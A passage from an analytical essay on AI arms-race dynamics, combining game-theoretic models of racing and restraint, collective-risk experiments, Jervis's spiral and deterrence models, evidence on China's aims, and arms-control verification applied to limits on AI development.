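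Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the danger is equivalent to h = 0.9. One firm is at the edge of safety with a small lead. If it slows until its rival catches up, and both firms then race, its expected profits are worth 0.3396. If it races from the start, they are worth 0.3448, which is only about 1.5% more but enough to make it race. With the same danger and technology, it would do better to slow down if it expected the rival to catch up and then pace alongside it.

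These values of h are hazards per unit of the model's time, not annual probabilities. In the example, firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time. If that corresponds to 10% a year, a unit is 30 years, and the cutoffs are hazards of about 1.7% and 3.3% a year. On that scale, however, racing raises a firm's profits by only about 7% a year if its rival stands still. If capability brought in money faster, the cutoffs would rise in proportion. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which firms race above a critical market size even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

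Timing matters as well as the size of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, systems that are already beyond the safe level go on creating risk during a pause, until safety knowledge catches up. A leader slightly beyond that level may find it worthwhile to wait, but one far beyond it may race forever, because waiting would mean a long period of lost growth during which the danger would continue. If firms insist on clear evidence of danger before they slow down, they may get it only when slowing down is no longer worthwhile.

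If faster safety research raises g from 1/2 to 3/4, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Patience also makes pacing easier to sustain when danger grows with distance from the safe level, because the worst risks of a race come late. Firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so any concern for the rest of humanity would make pacing easier still. It would be harder to sustain if a leader valued winning for its own sake.

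### When one rival is ahead

One rival is usually ahead, and a danger large enough to make the leader stop may not be large enough to stop the one behind. Roussel and colleagues, in their preprint of May 2026, model a state that is ahead and one that is behind. Each either pauses or races. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses has no such risk. Pausing here means continuing carefully, and one of the states still eventually builds superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − a, where a is the size of the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a disaster.

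A state is willing to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ (a/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))(1 − p) − 1,

where p is its chance of winning if both make the same choice. The symbol σ stands for technological uncertainty: when it is small, even a slight advantage in capability or speed almost settles the contest. The formula contains 1 − p, the state's chance of losing, so a state that is further behind needs a larger disaster to deter it.

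Roussel and colleagues name four outcomes. In *preemption* both states race. In *trust* they may both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. In *subversion* the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it. In *safe harmony* both pause. The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest (a = 1) in which small advantages matter a lot (σ = 0.1). In the right-hand column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

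| Cost of disaster, C | States level | One clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe harmony |
| 10 | Safe harmony | Safe harmony |

When the states are level, trust begins at C = 1.6 and safe harmony at 8.9. With a clear leader, subversion begins at about 1.4, and both states hold back once C reaches 3.6. A lead can therefore make restraint easier, because a confident leader will pause without any assurance, and the other state only has to decide whether a reckless attempt to overtake is worth the risk. It will make the attempt if the disaster is not quite bad enough to deter it.

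These results fit the simpler model reasonably well. If losing is worth 0 and winning 1, a disaster nine times as bad as W corresponds to C = 4. Two evenly matched states are then in the trust region, and the essay's formula likewise gives a stag hunt at q = 15%.

Uncertainty about the contest makes restraint easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, two evenly matched states reach the trust region at C = 0.8 and safe harmony at C = 2.2. So a government that believes a few months will decide everything must fear disaster much more before it stops than one that doubts extra speed would bring victory. This is one reason Aschenbrenner can expect extreme risks and still want to race.

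Roussel and colleagues assume that both states consider disaster equally bad and know who is ahead. They also assume that a pause is perfectly safe and that the race ends when one side succeeds. Other assumptions give bleaker results. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the contest between the United States and China starts as a prisoner's dilemma. In this model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

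### What people do when they share a danger

In a 2008 experiment, Manfred Milinski and colleagues had strangers face a shared risk of losing money. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design and repeats part of the experiment. Six people each received €40, and in each of ten rounds, each could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the group.

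If the members share the burden equally, each pays €20 to reach the target and keeps €20. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. At 10% the group therefore has no common financial interest in reaching the target, and at 50% it only breaks even. At 90% the game resembles a stag hunt, in which everybody does best if all pay, but paying is useless if too few others do.

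Most groups missed the target, and even at a 90% risk of loss only about half reached it. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that many groups failed by a small margin, which is the worst possible result because their members had contributed nearly the full amount needed and could still lose the rest of their money. A large danger increased contributions but did not guarantee success, even though each group knew exactly how much it needed.

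Governments usually lack that information. Barrett's theoretical paper *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2012) showed that if countries know the threshold at which a catastrophe begins, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, a treaty can easily coordinate them. In such a case, as Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe", because a country that cheats may bring the disaster on itself. When the net benefit is smaller, treaties typically achieve only modest cuts in emissions. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not change these results, but uncertainty about the threshold typically makes coordination collapse.

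Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this theory in the laboratory for *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). When groups knew the threshold, fear of crossing it turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and they were virtually certain to avoid crossing it. Uncertainty about the threshold turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Their later experiment, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty makes cooperation break down. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each of the ten players could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

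If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, buying another expensive chip cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the payment for the chip, which is well below the €1 price. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, the chip cuts the chance of disaster by about ten points and is worth €1.55 to the buyer alone. A selfish player gains by buying when the range is narrower than about 16 chips, provided that the others have bought enough to bring the total into that range.

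| Where the threshold lay | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| 145–155 | 40% |
| 140–160 | 0% |
| 135–165 | 0% |
| 100–200 | 0% |

The results change between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the calculation predicts. With only ten groups in each row, the percentages are rough, but the pattern supports Barrett's theory.

Hurlstone and colleagues thought the single round of decisions was unrealistic, and that in practice a warning would arrive after years of uncertainty. They gave 240 people a ten-round game much like Milinski's, with an expected threshold of $120. Some groups knew this figure. Others knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these groups received a warning that narrowed the range. The table gives the share of groups that contributed at least $120.

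| What the group knew | Average contribution | Groups reaching $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The share of successful groups rose from 30% to 70%, but this increase was not statistically significant, again because each condition had only ten groups. Even with the precise warning, only 20% of groups reached $132, the amount that guaranteed their safety. An equal share of that was $22 per member, only $2 more than an equal share of $120.

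These experiments were about climate change, where some researchers place the critical concentration of carbon dioxide anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. The problem may be similar for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. A government can accept that some level would be fatal and still expect the next system to be safe. Tests that identify the dangerous level would help restraint, but the experiments suggest they would have to be quite precise. The comparison is imperfect, since the students stood to lose only a few dollars, and two great powers would each be less able to leave the effort to others.

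*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests this more directly. Players in pairs repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who gave the same game to AI language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report that the race lasted nine rounds on average and the winner received a prize of 100. The more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, the higher their risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

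People did not respond clearly to the difference between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90%. Their unsafe choices depended more on whether they were ahead or behind, what the opponent had just done and how they had begun. This may be partly because a single unsafe step is enough to win. Over nine rounds, two players who always play safe get 59 points each, because they share the prize. A player who takes one unsafe step against such an opponent can expect about 103 points at a maximum risk of 60% and 99 at 90%. A danger that seems enormous for repeated unsafe play may therefore barely discourage the single unsafe step that sets off a race. However, the danger in this game struck only the winner, so the game tests how people weigh risk against position more than how they would respond to a shared disaster.

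### When rivals disagree about the danger

In the models above, both sides mostly share the same estimate of the danger. Suppose one state thinks q is 5% and its rival thinks it is 30%, with |D| = 9W for both. According to the first table, the confident state does better by building, whatever its rival does. The worried state would hold back if it thought the other was at least 26% likely to hold back too, but it knows the other will build. It then expects −2.7 from joining the race and −3.4 from staying out, so it builds too, despite believing that the race carries a 30% chance of catastrophe.

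The confident state would also prefer mutual restraint, worth 0 to it, to the race, worth −0.45. It builds because it could get 0.5 by building alone. In principle, the worried state, which values an end to the race at 2.7, could offer a continuing benefit worth more than 0.5 in return for restraint. Otherwise, the worried state has to change its rival's estimate of the danger. Raising that estimate from 5% to 12% would turn the rival's own payoffs into a stag hunt, but the rival would still need to be about 81% sure that the worried state would hold back before doing so itself.

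Rivals have difficulty persuading each other of a danger because a state that is behind has a reason to exaggerate it so that the leader slows down. A leader that calls for restraint may look as if it wants to preserve its lead, which is how the *Global Times* interpreted Amodei's proposal. Evidence that both sides can check is therefore more persuasive than either side's warnings.

Experts' estimates of the danger vary too much to settle the matter. According to Roussel and colleagues, researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction is often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Roussel and colleagues based their figure of 15% partly on these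 surveys and acknowledge considerable uncertainty. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, q\* is 10%, and researchers are split almost evenly on whether the danger is at least that large. But the survey questions were about the effects of AI in general, while q is the chance that the winner of a race loses control, which could be higher or lower.

The people who run AI companies disagree too. The online essay reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the risk at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is "probably non-negligible". In 2023 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Musk did not sign it, although his estimate is among the highest, and neither did Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Someone could sign such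 a statement whether they put the risk at 1% or 30%.

Heads of government have revealed even less. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, but he could have done so whether he thought the chance was 1% or 20%. If |D| = 9W, a leader who believed it was 1% would race whatever the United States did, while one who believed it was 20% would hold back if he thought the United States was at least 44% likely to hold back too.

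## Whether treating a rival as an enemy makes it one

A state's own conduct partly determines how far it can trust its rival to hold back. Arming against a neighbour that only wants to be safe may frighten it into arming too, while making concessions to a neighbour that wants to expand may invite further demands. Jervis described both possibilities in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and supporters of adversarial and cooperative stances often disagree because each side fears a different one.

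### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes its rival, believing this will improve the rival's behaviour. The rival becomes frightened or angry, so it expands its aims or becomes more willing to fight. The first state concludes that its threat was too mild and makes a stronger one. Two states with only minor disagreements can end up at war this way.

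In the deterrence model, the first mistake is a concession. The state that concedes expects goodwill in return, but an ambitious rival believes its own threats won the concession, so it threatens again and asks for more. When the first state finally stands firm, the rival does not believe the warning and goes too far. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on Jervis's chapter, sets out what each model implies:

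| | Spiral model: the rival wants security | Deterrence model: the rival wants more |
|---|---|---|
| **After a concession** | It relaxes and behaves better | It sees weakness, demands more and discounts later warnings |
| **After a threat** | It becomes more hostile and readier to fight | It backs down |

The predictions are opposite, but they are hard to test because governments usually mix threats with concessions. If the rival becomes more hostile, one adviser can blame the last threat and another the last concession. An adviser who believes in deterrence can also say the threat was too weak.

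The handout gives a psychological reason why governments overlook their own part in a spiral. Officials think circumstances forced them to arm and assume the rival knows this, so when the rival arms in response, they take it for unprovoked malice. Schoolbooks that leave out the harm a country has done to others have a similar effect.

Concessions are most dangerous when the rival knows it is an aggressor, because it will assume that everyone else knows it too. They are safer when the rival's claim is legitimate, or when the rival sincerely believes it is. The danger also depends on what a state gives away, since territory and weapons make the rival stronger and let it demand things that were previously out of its reach.

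Some scholars doubt that misperception is the main problem. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato, 2026) argues that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If so, two governments could understand each other's fears perfectly and still arm, and a friendlier tone would change little.

### Mistaken races and failed appeasement

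*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) recounts how leading American experts in the late 1950s believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use this "missile gap" for blackmail or a surprise attack. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear planning at RAND, later revealed that a 1961 American intelligence estimate counted four Soviet missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about 40. The American army and navy had doubted the gap, but their dissent had little influence. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the rush to close the supposed gap hastened the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning.

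Overestimating Soviet missiles led to a spiral only if the American buildup made the Soviet Union more dangerous. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers than the United States. This could have been a response to the American buildup, but an ambitious Soviet Union might have built the missiles anyway. War on the Rocks describes three Cold War studies whose sponsors worried that the idea of action and reaction had misled American arms policy. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that the Soviet Union built weapons whether the United States built or cut its own. Neither of Jervis's models covers a rival that hardly responds to the other side's actions.

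The Allied race for the atomic bomb also rested on a mistake. Many of the scientists who pushed for it feared that Germany would build one first, but in June 1942 German officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Hitler decided against a crash programme. The American project used 0.4% of the country's output in 1944. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to press for a bomb, given how little they knew in 1942.

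The Manhattan Project could hardly have made Germany more hostile, since the two countries were already at war. Its main effect was on the Soviet Union, which stole American secrets and built its own bomb sooner. The United States had entered the race for fear of a German bomb, but almost all the project's scientists stayed on after Allied investigators found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near building one.

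The 1930s are the classic case for the deterrence model. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where most people spoke German. Germany's claim seemed somewhat legitimate, but the territory also contained the fortifications that protected the rest of the country. In March 1939, Hitler occupied much of what remained. When Britain then promised to defend Poland, he doubted that the leaders he had met at Munich would fight, and he invaded. Britain had misjudged the effect of its concession and Hitler misjudged the warning that followed, which are the two misperceptions in the deterrence model.

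The evidence from other cases is mixed. Kennedy's gesture of 1963 drew Soviet concessions, as the spiral model predicts, but the Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme during the détente of the 1970s. Japan in the 1930s fits neither model well. Its leaders were expansionist partly because they were frightened. They expected a war with the West and wanted control of Asia's raw materials so that they would not run short. Reassuring them would have meant letting them keep much of China.

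Scholars still dispute whether the Cold War, the best-documented rivalry, was a security dilemma. Jervis admits in *Psychology and Security* that his own answer has changed over the years. In *War and Misperception*, he writes that it is often hard to tell afterwards whether a government misread its rival's motives or the situation the rival faced.

### Experiments on how people see rivals

Experiments can isolate causes that are hard to separate in history. Gries, in *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, had 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students play a game with real incentives. In the usual version of this game, striking first costs the attacker a little and the victim a lot, so a player who feels safe has no reason to strike. Chinese and Japanese students struck first more often against each other and against Americans than against compatriots, apparently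 because fear of a foreigner was enough to make them attack.

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested an obvious remedy, asking people to imagine how things look from the other side. They ran a survey experiment on the American and Chinese publics, each considering the other country. They found the kind of thinking that produces a security dilemma in both countries, and more of it in China. Taking the other side's perspective significantly changed which policies people preferred, but it often made them favour escalation.

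*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College study, suggests that treating a rival as an enemy makes it one when people already feel threatened. If people believe another country sees theirs as an enemy, imagining that country's view makes them think an attack is more likely. Being good at seeing other people's perspectives does not prevent this. Abbe describes a task in which a partner asks the participant to move objects, some of which the partner cannot see. About 65% of the American students moved the wrong object or asked for clarification at least once, while only one Chinese student did, though a similar study of British and Taiwanese adults found much the same biases in both groups. Despite the Chinese students' better performance, Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China.

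Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tried four other remedies in parallel experiments in the two countries, in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about trade, nuclear deterrence, the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, or how each side may frighten the other. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. A survey prompt is a weak treatment, though, and years of inspections or joint work might do more. In a laboratory game, Yoder and Haynes found that reassurance could work, but less well than theory predicts, and that its success depended heavily on how much the players trusted each other beforehand.

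Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argued in 2007 that ordinary errors of judgement favour hawks, the advisers who recommend suspicion and force. *Shooting From the Hip* (Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, 2025) reports that the pair listed biases psychologists had found over four decades, and that every one pushed people in a conflict towards a more hawkish choice. Overconfident leaders expect to win, and leaders who hate losses will gamble to avoid a certain loss. People also think less of a proposal when they learn that their opponent made it, a bias called reactive devaluation, so a real concession may look like a trick.

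Rathbun and colleagues tested a related idea on American adults. Those who had to answer quickly chose a more forceful response to a foreign challenge, while those who had to think carefully became more cooperative. The paper suggests that quick retaliation helped early humans deter attackers, which would explain the habit. But that is little reason for a government with nuclear weapons to retaliate quickly when it has only a few minutes to decide.

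Groups do not correct these errors. In three large experiments, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) found that groups were as biased as individuals, with or without a leader and whether their members were alike or different. In a later experiment, groups at first rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when they received new information. Most of these subjects were ordinary citizens, but Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from political elites and the public and found that they differed less than political scientists had supposed.

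Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* adds that feeling powerful makes people see more threats, and suggests that leaders of rising states may feel more fear than leaders of declining ones. In Fearon's account of how shifts in power lead to war, the declining state has more reason to be afraid. If Pomeroy is right, the country that leads in a technology may also overestimate the threat from the one behind it.

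The experiments give governments a reason to demand better evidence before they conclude that a rival is hostile, because they are likely to reach that conclusion too easily. This doesn't prove the hawks wrong about a particular rival, since an observer biased toward seeing hostility would have been right about Hitler in 1938.

### "Competition", "caution" and the language of a race

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied a similar suspicion to AI in the Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?* He distinguished two frames for thinking about AI that could automate scientific progress. In the "competition" frame, it matters most which government or company develops such AI first. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from haste. The worst is AI with goals of its own, and the second worst is a world in which rival coalitions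 with very advanced technology try to outpace or attack one another.

Karnofsky expected people to overrate competition, for reasons that have little to do with its merits:

- It is more exciting to help the good side beat the bad side than to help everyone avoid an impersonal disaster.
- People are overconfident about who the good side is.
- Speeding up a favoured country or company can be lucrative.
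- Falling behind a frightening rival is easy to imagine, while AI that escapes control sounds like science fiction.

These reasons explain why the competition frame would spread even if it were wrong, but they don't show that it is wrong. Karnofsky took both frames seriously and thought the choice between them depended largely on how hard it is to make AI do what its designers intend. He cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Their estimates of the chance that AI failing to do what its designers intend would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. He also noted that someone in the caution frame might favor moving fast now so that one country would be able to slow down later.

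In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of racing from the dangers of talking about a race. Describing AI development as a race can do harm before any race exists, because it presents other countries as opponents to beat and makes joint work on safety harder to defend. It may also persuade those countries to start racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh urged researchers to describe AI development in terms that favour cooperation.

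AI may be especially open to this kind of error. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who points out that a country can fake an advance in AI fairly easily, and that its rivals may then spend heavily trying to copy something that does not exist. But if a rival really is racing, avoiding the word "race" will not slow that rival down.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

American advocates of racing point to what Chinese companies and institutions have said and done, such as Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence and the *Global Times*'s hostile reply to Amodei. China's armed forces call the United States the "strong enemy", according to Abbe. Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* mainly warns about escalation, but even its author doubts that either government's intentions are purely defensive.

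Others think China wants to use AI widely and is in no special hurry to build superintelligence. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 but set no date for superintelligence. China also proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI that summer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way, although they acknowledged that the rhetoric had moved towards one. On China's aims in general, Abbe quotes scholars who argued in 2025 that "the vision of China that exists in Washington is dangerously wrong" and that China does not seek global dominance.

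Neither body of evidence settles the question. A company's roadmap may be meant for investors, and it does not commit the state. A public plan to spread AI through the economy does not rule out a secret project, and offers of cooperation are easy to make. China's effort to make its own advanced chips is also ambiguous evidence. It intensified after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, as the spiral model predicts, but China had already set up a national fund for the industry in 2014.

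Abbe warns against mirror imaging, in which observers project their own aims onto a rival. Americans who expect superintelligence to decide everything may assume that the Chinese leadership expects the same. Chinese officials must also judge whether the United States is racing, and they have clearer evidence, since the American government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. There is good public evidence that Chinese companies want superintelligence but weaker evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build it, and evidence from 2025 could be out of date.

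### Telling fear from ambition

Glaser (2024) notes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, while an insecure state calls for a more complicated response. A government therefore needs to look for behavior that is likely from one kind of state and unlikely from the other. An arms buildup after a threat is a poor test, because an insecure state would arm for safety and a greedy one might arm to get its way.

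A better test is an offer that would make the rival safer without making it stronger, such as equal limits on the largest AI projects, with inspection on both sides. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be frightened or ambitious. If a frightened rival would accept such an offer 60% of the time and an ambitious one 15% of the time, acceptance raises the chance that the rival is frightened from 50% to 80%. Refusal lowers it only to 32%, because a frightened state might also refuse, for example if it thought inspectors would pick out targets for sabotage. Agreement to a hotline is much weaker evidence. If a frightened rival would agree to one 90% of the time and an ambitious one 80%, agreement raises the chance that the rival is frightened only to 53%.

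A rival also reveals its motives by what it does after getting what it said it needed. Germany's move beyond the German-speaking areas in March 1939 was so informative because it went further than Hitler's stated grievance. The comparable sign in AI would be the Chinese government winning relief from American pressure and then hiding large training projects that breached agreed limits. If it instead slowed its most advanced projects and let inspectors confirm this, fear would be the better explanation. The United States could give China the same kind of evidence about its own motives.

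Such a test takes time, since companies plan data centres years ahead and a pause of a few months might produce no visible response. It also carries a risk. The United States would learn more about China's aims by easing the controls on advanced chips than by setting up a hotline, but if China turned out to be ambitious, it would keep the chips.

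## Whether cheating can be detected in time

The equal limits and mutual inspections suggested above as a test of a rival's motives protect a state only if inspectors would notice a breach in time for it to respond. Even governments that want such limits find it hard to agree on inspections. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, where they could also spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that each government chose its figure by deciding how much doubt it could live with, and that neither figure came from a scientist. The two never agreed, so the test ban of that August left out underground explosions.

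### Proof of compliance and loss of secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom limit their arms mainly because inspections can reveal military weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base, or see how weak the rest of the army is. They think fear of secret cheating does not explain the rarity of arms control, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side look.

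In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. A workable deal has to be both transparent and secure. It is transparent if secret arming is so likely to be caught that it is not worth trying. It is secure if the watching state does not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

The transparency condition depends on how fast the secret work could succeed. In each period the arming state can pay k for work that succeeds with probability λ. If the work fails, the other side notices it with probability τ. The deal creates a surplus S, because nobody pays for an arms race or a war, and the watching state can offer up to the whole of S as a reward for compliance. If G is what a successful cheat gains compared with being punished, and δ is the discount factor, the state complies when

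δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Without k, which only makes compliance easier, the condition becomes τ ≥ λ(G − S)/[(1 − λ)S]. If success is worth five times the surplus and the secret work has a 5% chance of succeeding each month, monitors need at least a 21% chance of noticing it each month. If the work has a 10% chance of succeeding each month, they need at least a 44% chance.

More access raises τ but also makes an attack more tempting to the side that has it. If deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible. Without this conflict, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting the weapon, because with good enough monitoring a state would gain no more by cheating than by arming without a deal. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and their main results still hold.

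Iraq is their most striking example. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, intending to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal a weapons project. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq therefore had a strong reason to obstruct inspectors even if it had no weapons, so the obstruction was weak evidence that it had them. American officials nonetheless took it as a sign that Saddam had something to hide.

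Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so France insisted on inspections. Britain resisted, partly because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. British officials feared that if France learned of the shortages, it would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it.

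Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The documents they cite show that officials worried about what inspectors would see, but a government that doesn't want limits can also cite the risk of spying as an excuse. Colin Gray would say that hostile states had no interest in restraint. The best evidence against him is the negotiation over intermediate-range missiles, which failed in 1980–83 and succeeded in 1985–87, after the United States had proposed narrower inspections. This evidence is not conclusive, because Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Soviet leaders then decided that their generals' objections to inspection protected waste and incompetence more than military strength, and a different leadership might not have reached that conclusion.

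In principle, a neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying would remove the conflict. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and Saddam Hussein had little reason to trust the inspection teams in Iraq after the CIA had infiltrated them.

### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Some technologies are harder to inspect than others. Daley uses Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors will see.

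| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles in silos: satellites could count them | Warships: spies and news reports were enough |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel: states accepted intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, cyberweapons, spacecraft: no effective inspections |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check how it is being used. They learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections could show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

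Anti-satellite weapons, in the bottom right of the table, present both problems. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban them. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about other American uses of space.

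A technology's place in the table can change. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, while the talks that led to the 1972 agreement succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, though the missiles had also changed. Early military and civilian rockets stood on similar launch pads, but by the late 1960s the military ones were going into underground silos. Chip makers and data-centre operators might likewise be able to make AI easier to monitor by changing how they build, although inspectors would still get close to other secrets because AI has many uses.

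### How long a delay restraint can survive

A state that is certain to detect cheating may still detect it too late. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that either race or keep pace with safety research, and add a delay of length L between when a firm finishes a model internally and when it deploys it. During the delay, the model is invisible to the rival, earns no profit and creates no danger.

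Suppose both firms have been advancing at the safe speed g, and one secretly switches to full speed, 1. Its rival notices only when the first model developed at full speed appears, after a time L, and then switches to full speed too. By then the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps because both firms are moving at the same speed. Let B(L) be the value of cheating and P(0) the value of continued restraint. When the danger is high enough to make restraint worthwhile but not high enough to deter cheating by itself, restraint holds only if L is at most L\*, the delay at which B(L\*) = P(0).

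As before, α and β measure how a firm's profit responds to its own progress and its rival's, and r is its discount rate. If the danger is a constant h whenever the leading deployed model is beyond the safe level, integrating Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + βg + h and b = r − α + β + h. The first term is what the cheat earns while its rival is still holding back, and the second is what it earns once both are racing. The value of restraint is P(0) = 1/[r − g(α − β)].

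With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, P(0) is 1/2.5 = 0.4, a is 1.5 + h and b is 2 + h. Setting B(L\*) equal to 0.4 gives

e^(−(1.5 + h)L\*) = 0.8(2 + h)(1 − h), so L\* = −ln[0.8(2 + h)(1 − h)]/(1.5 + h).

At h = 0.6 the expression in square brackets is 0.8 × 2.6 × 0.4 = 0.832, and L\* is 0.184/2.1, or about 0.09. At h = 0.9 the expression is 0.8 × 2.9 × 0.1 = 0.232, and L\* is 1.461/2.4, or about 0.61.

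| Danger, h | Longest delay that restraint survives, L\* |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Restraint fails at any delay |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Restraint holds at any delay |

When a technology is more dangerous, slower detection can still deter cheating. A cheat benefits from its lead only until disaster strikes, and it can expect that to happen sooner, so the rival's response has less to do to discourage it. Once h reaches 1, cheating is not worthwhile even if the rival never notices.

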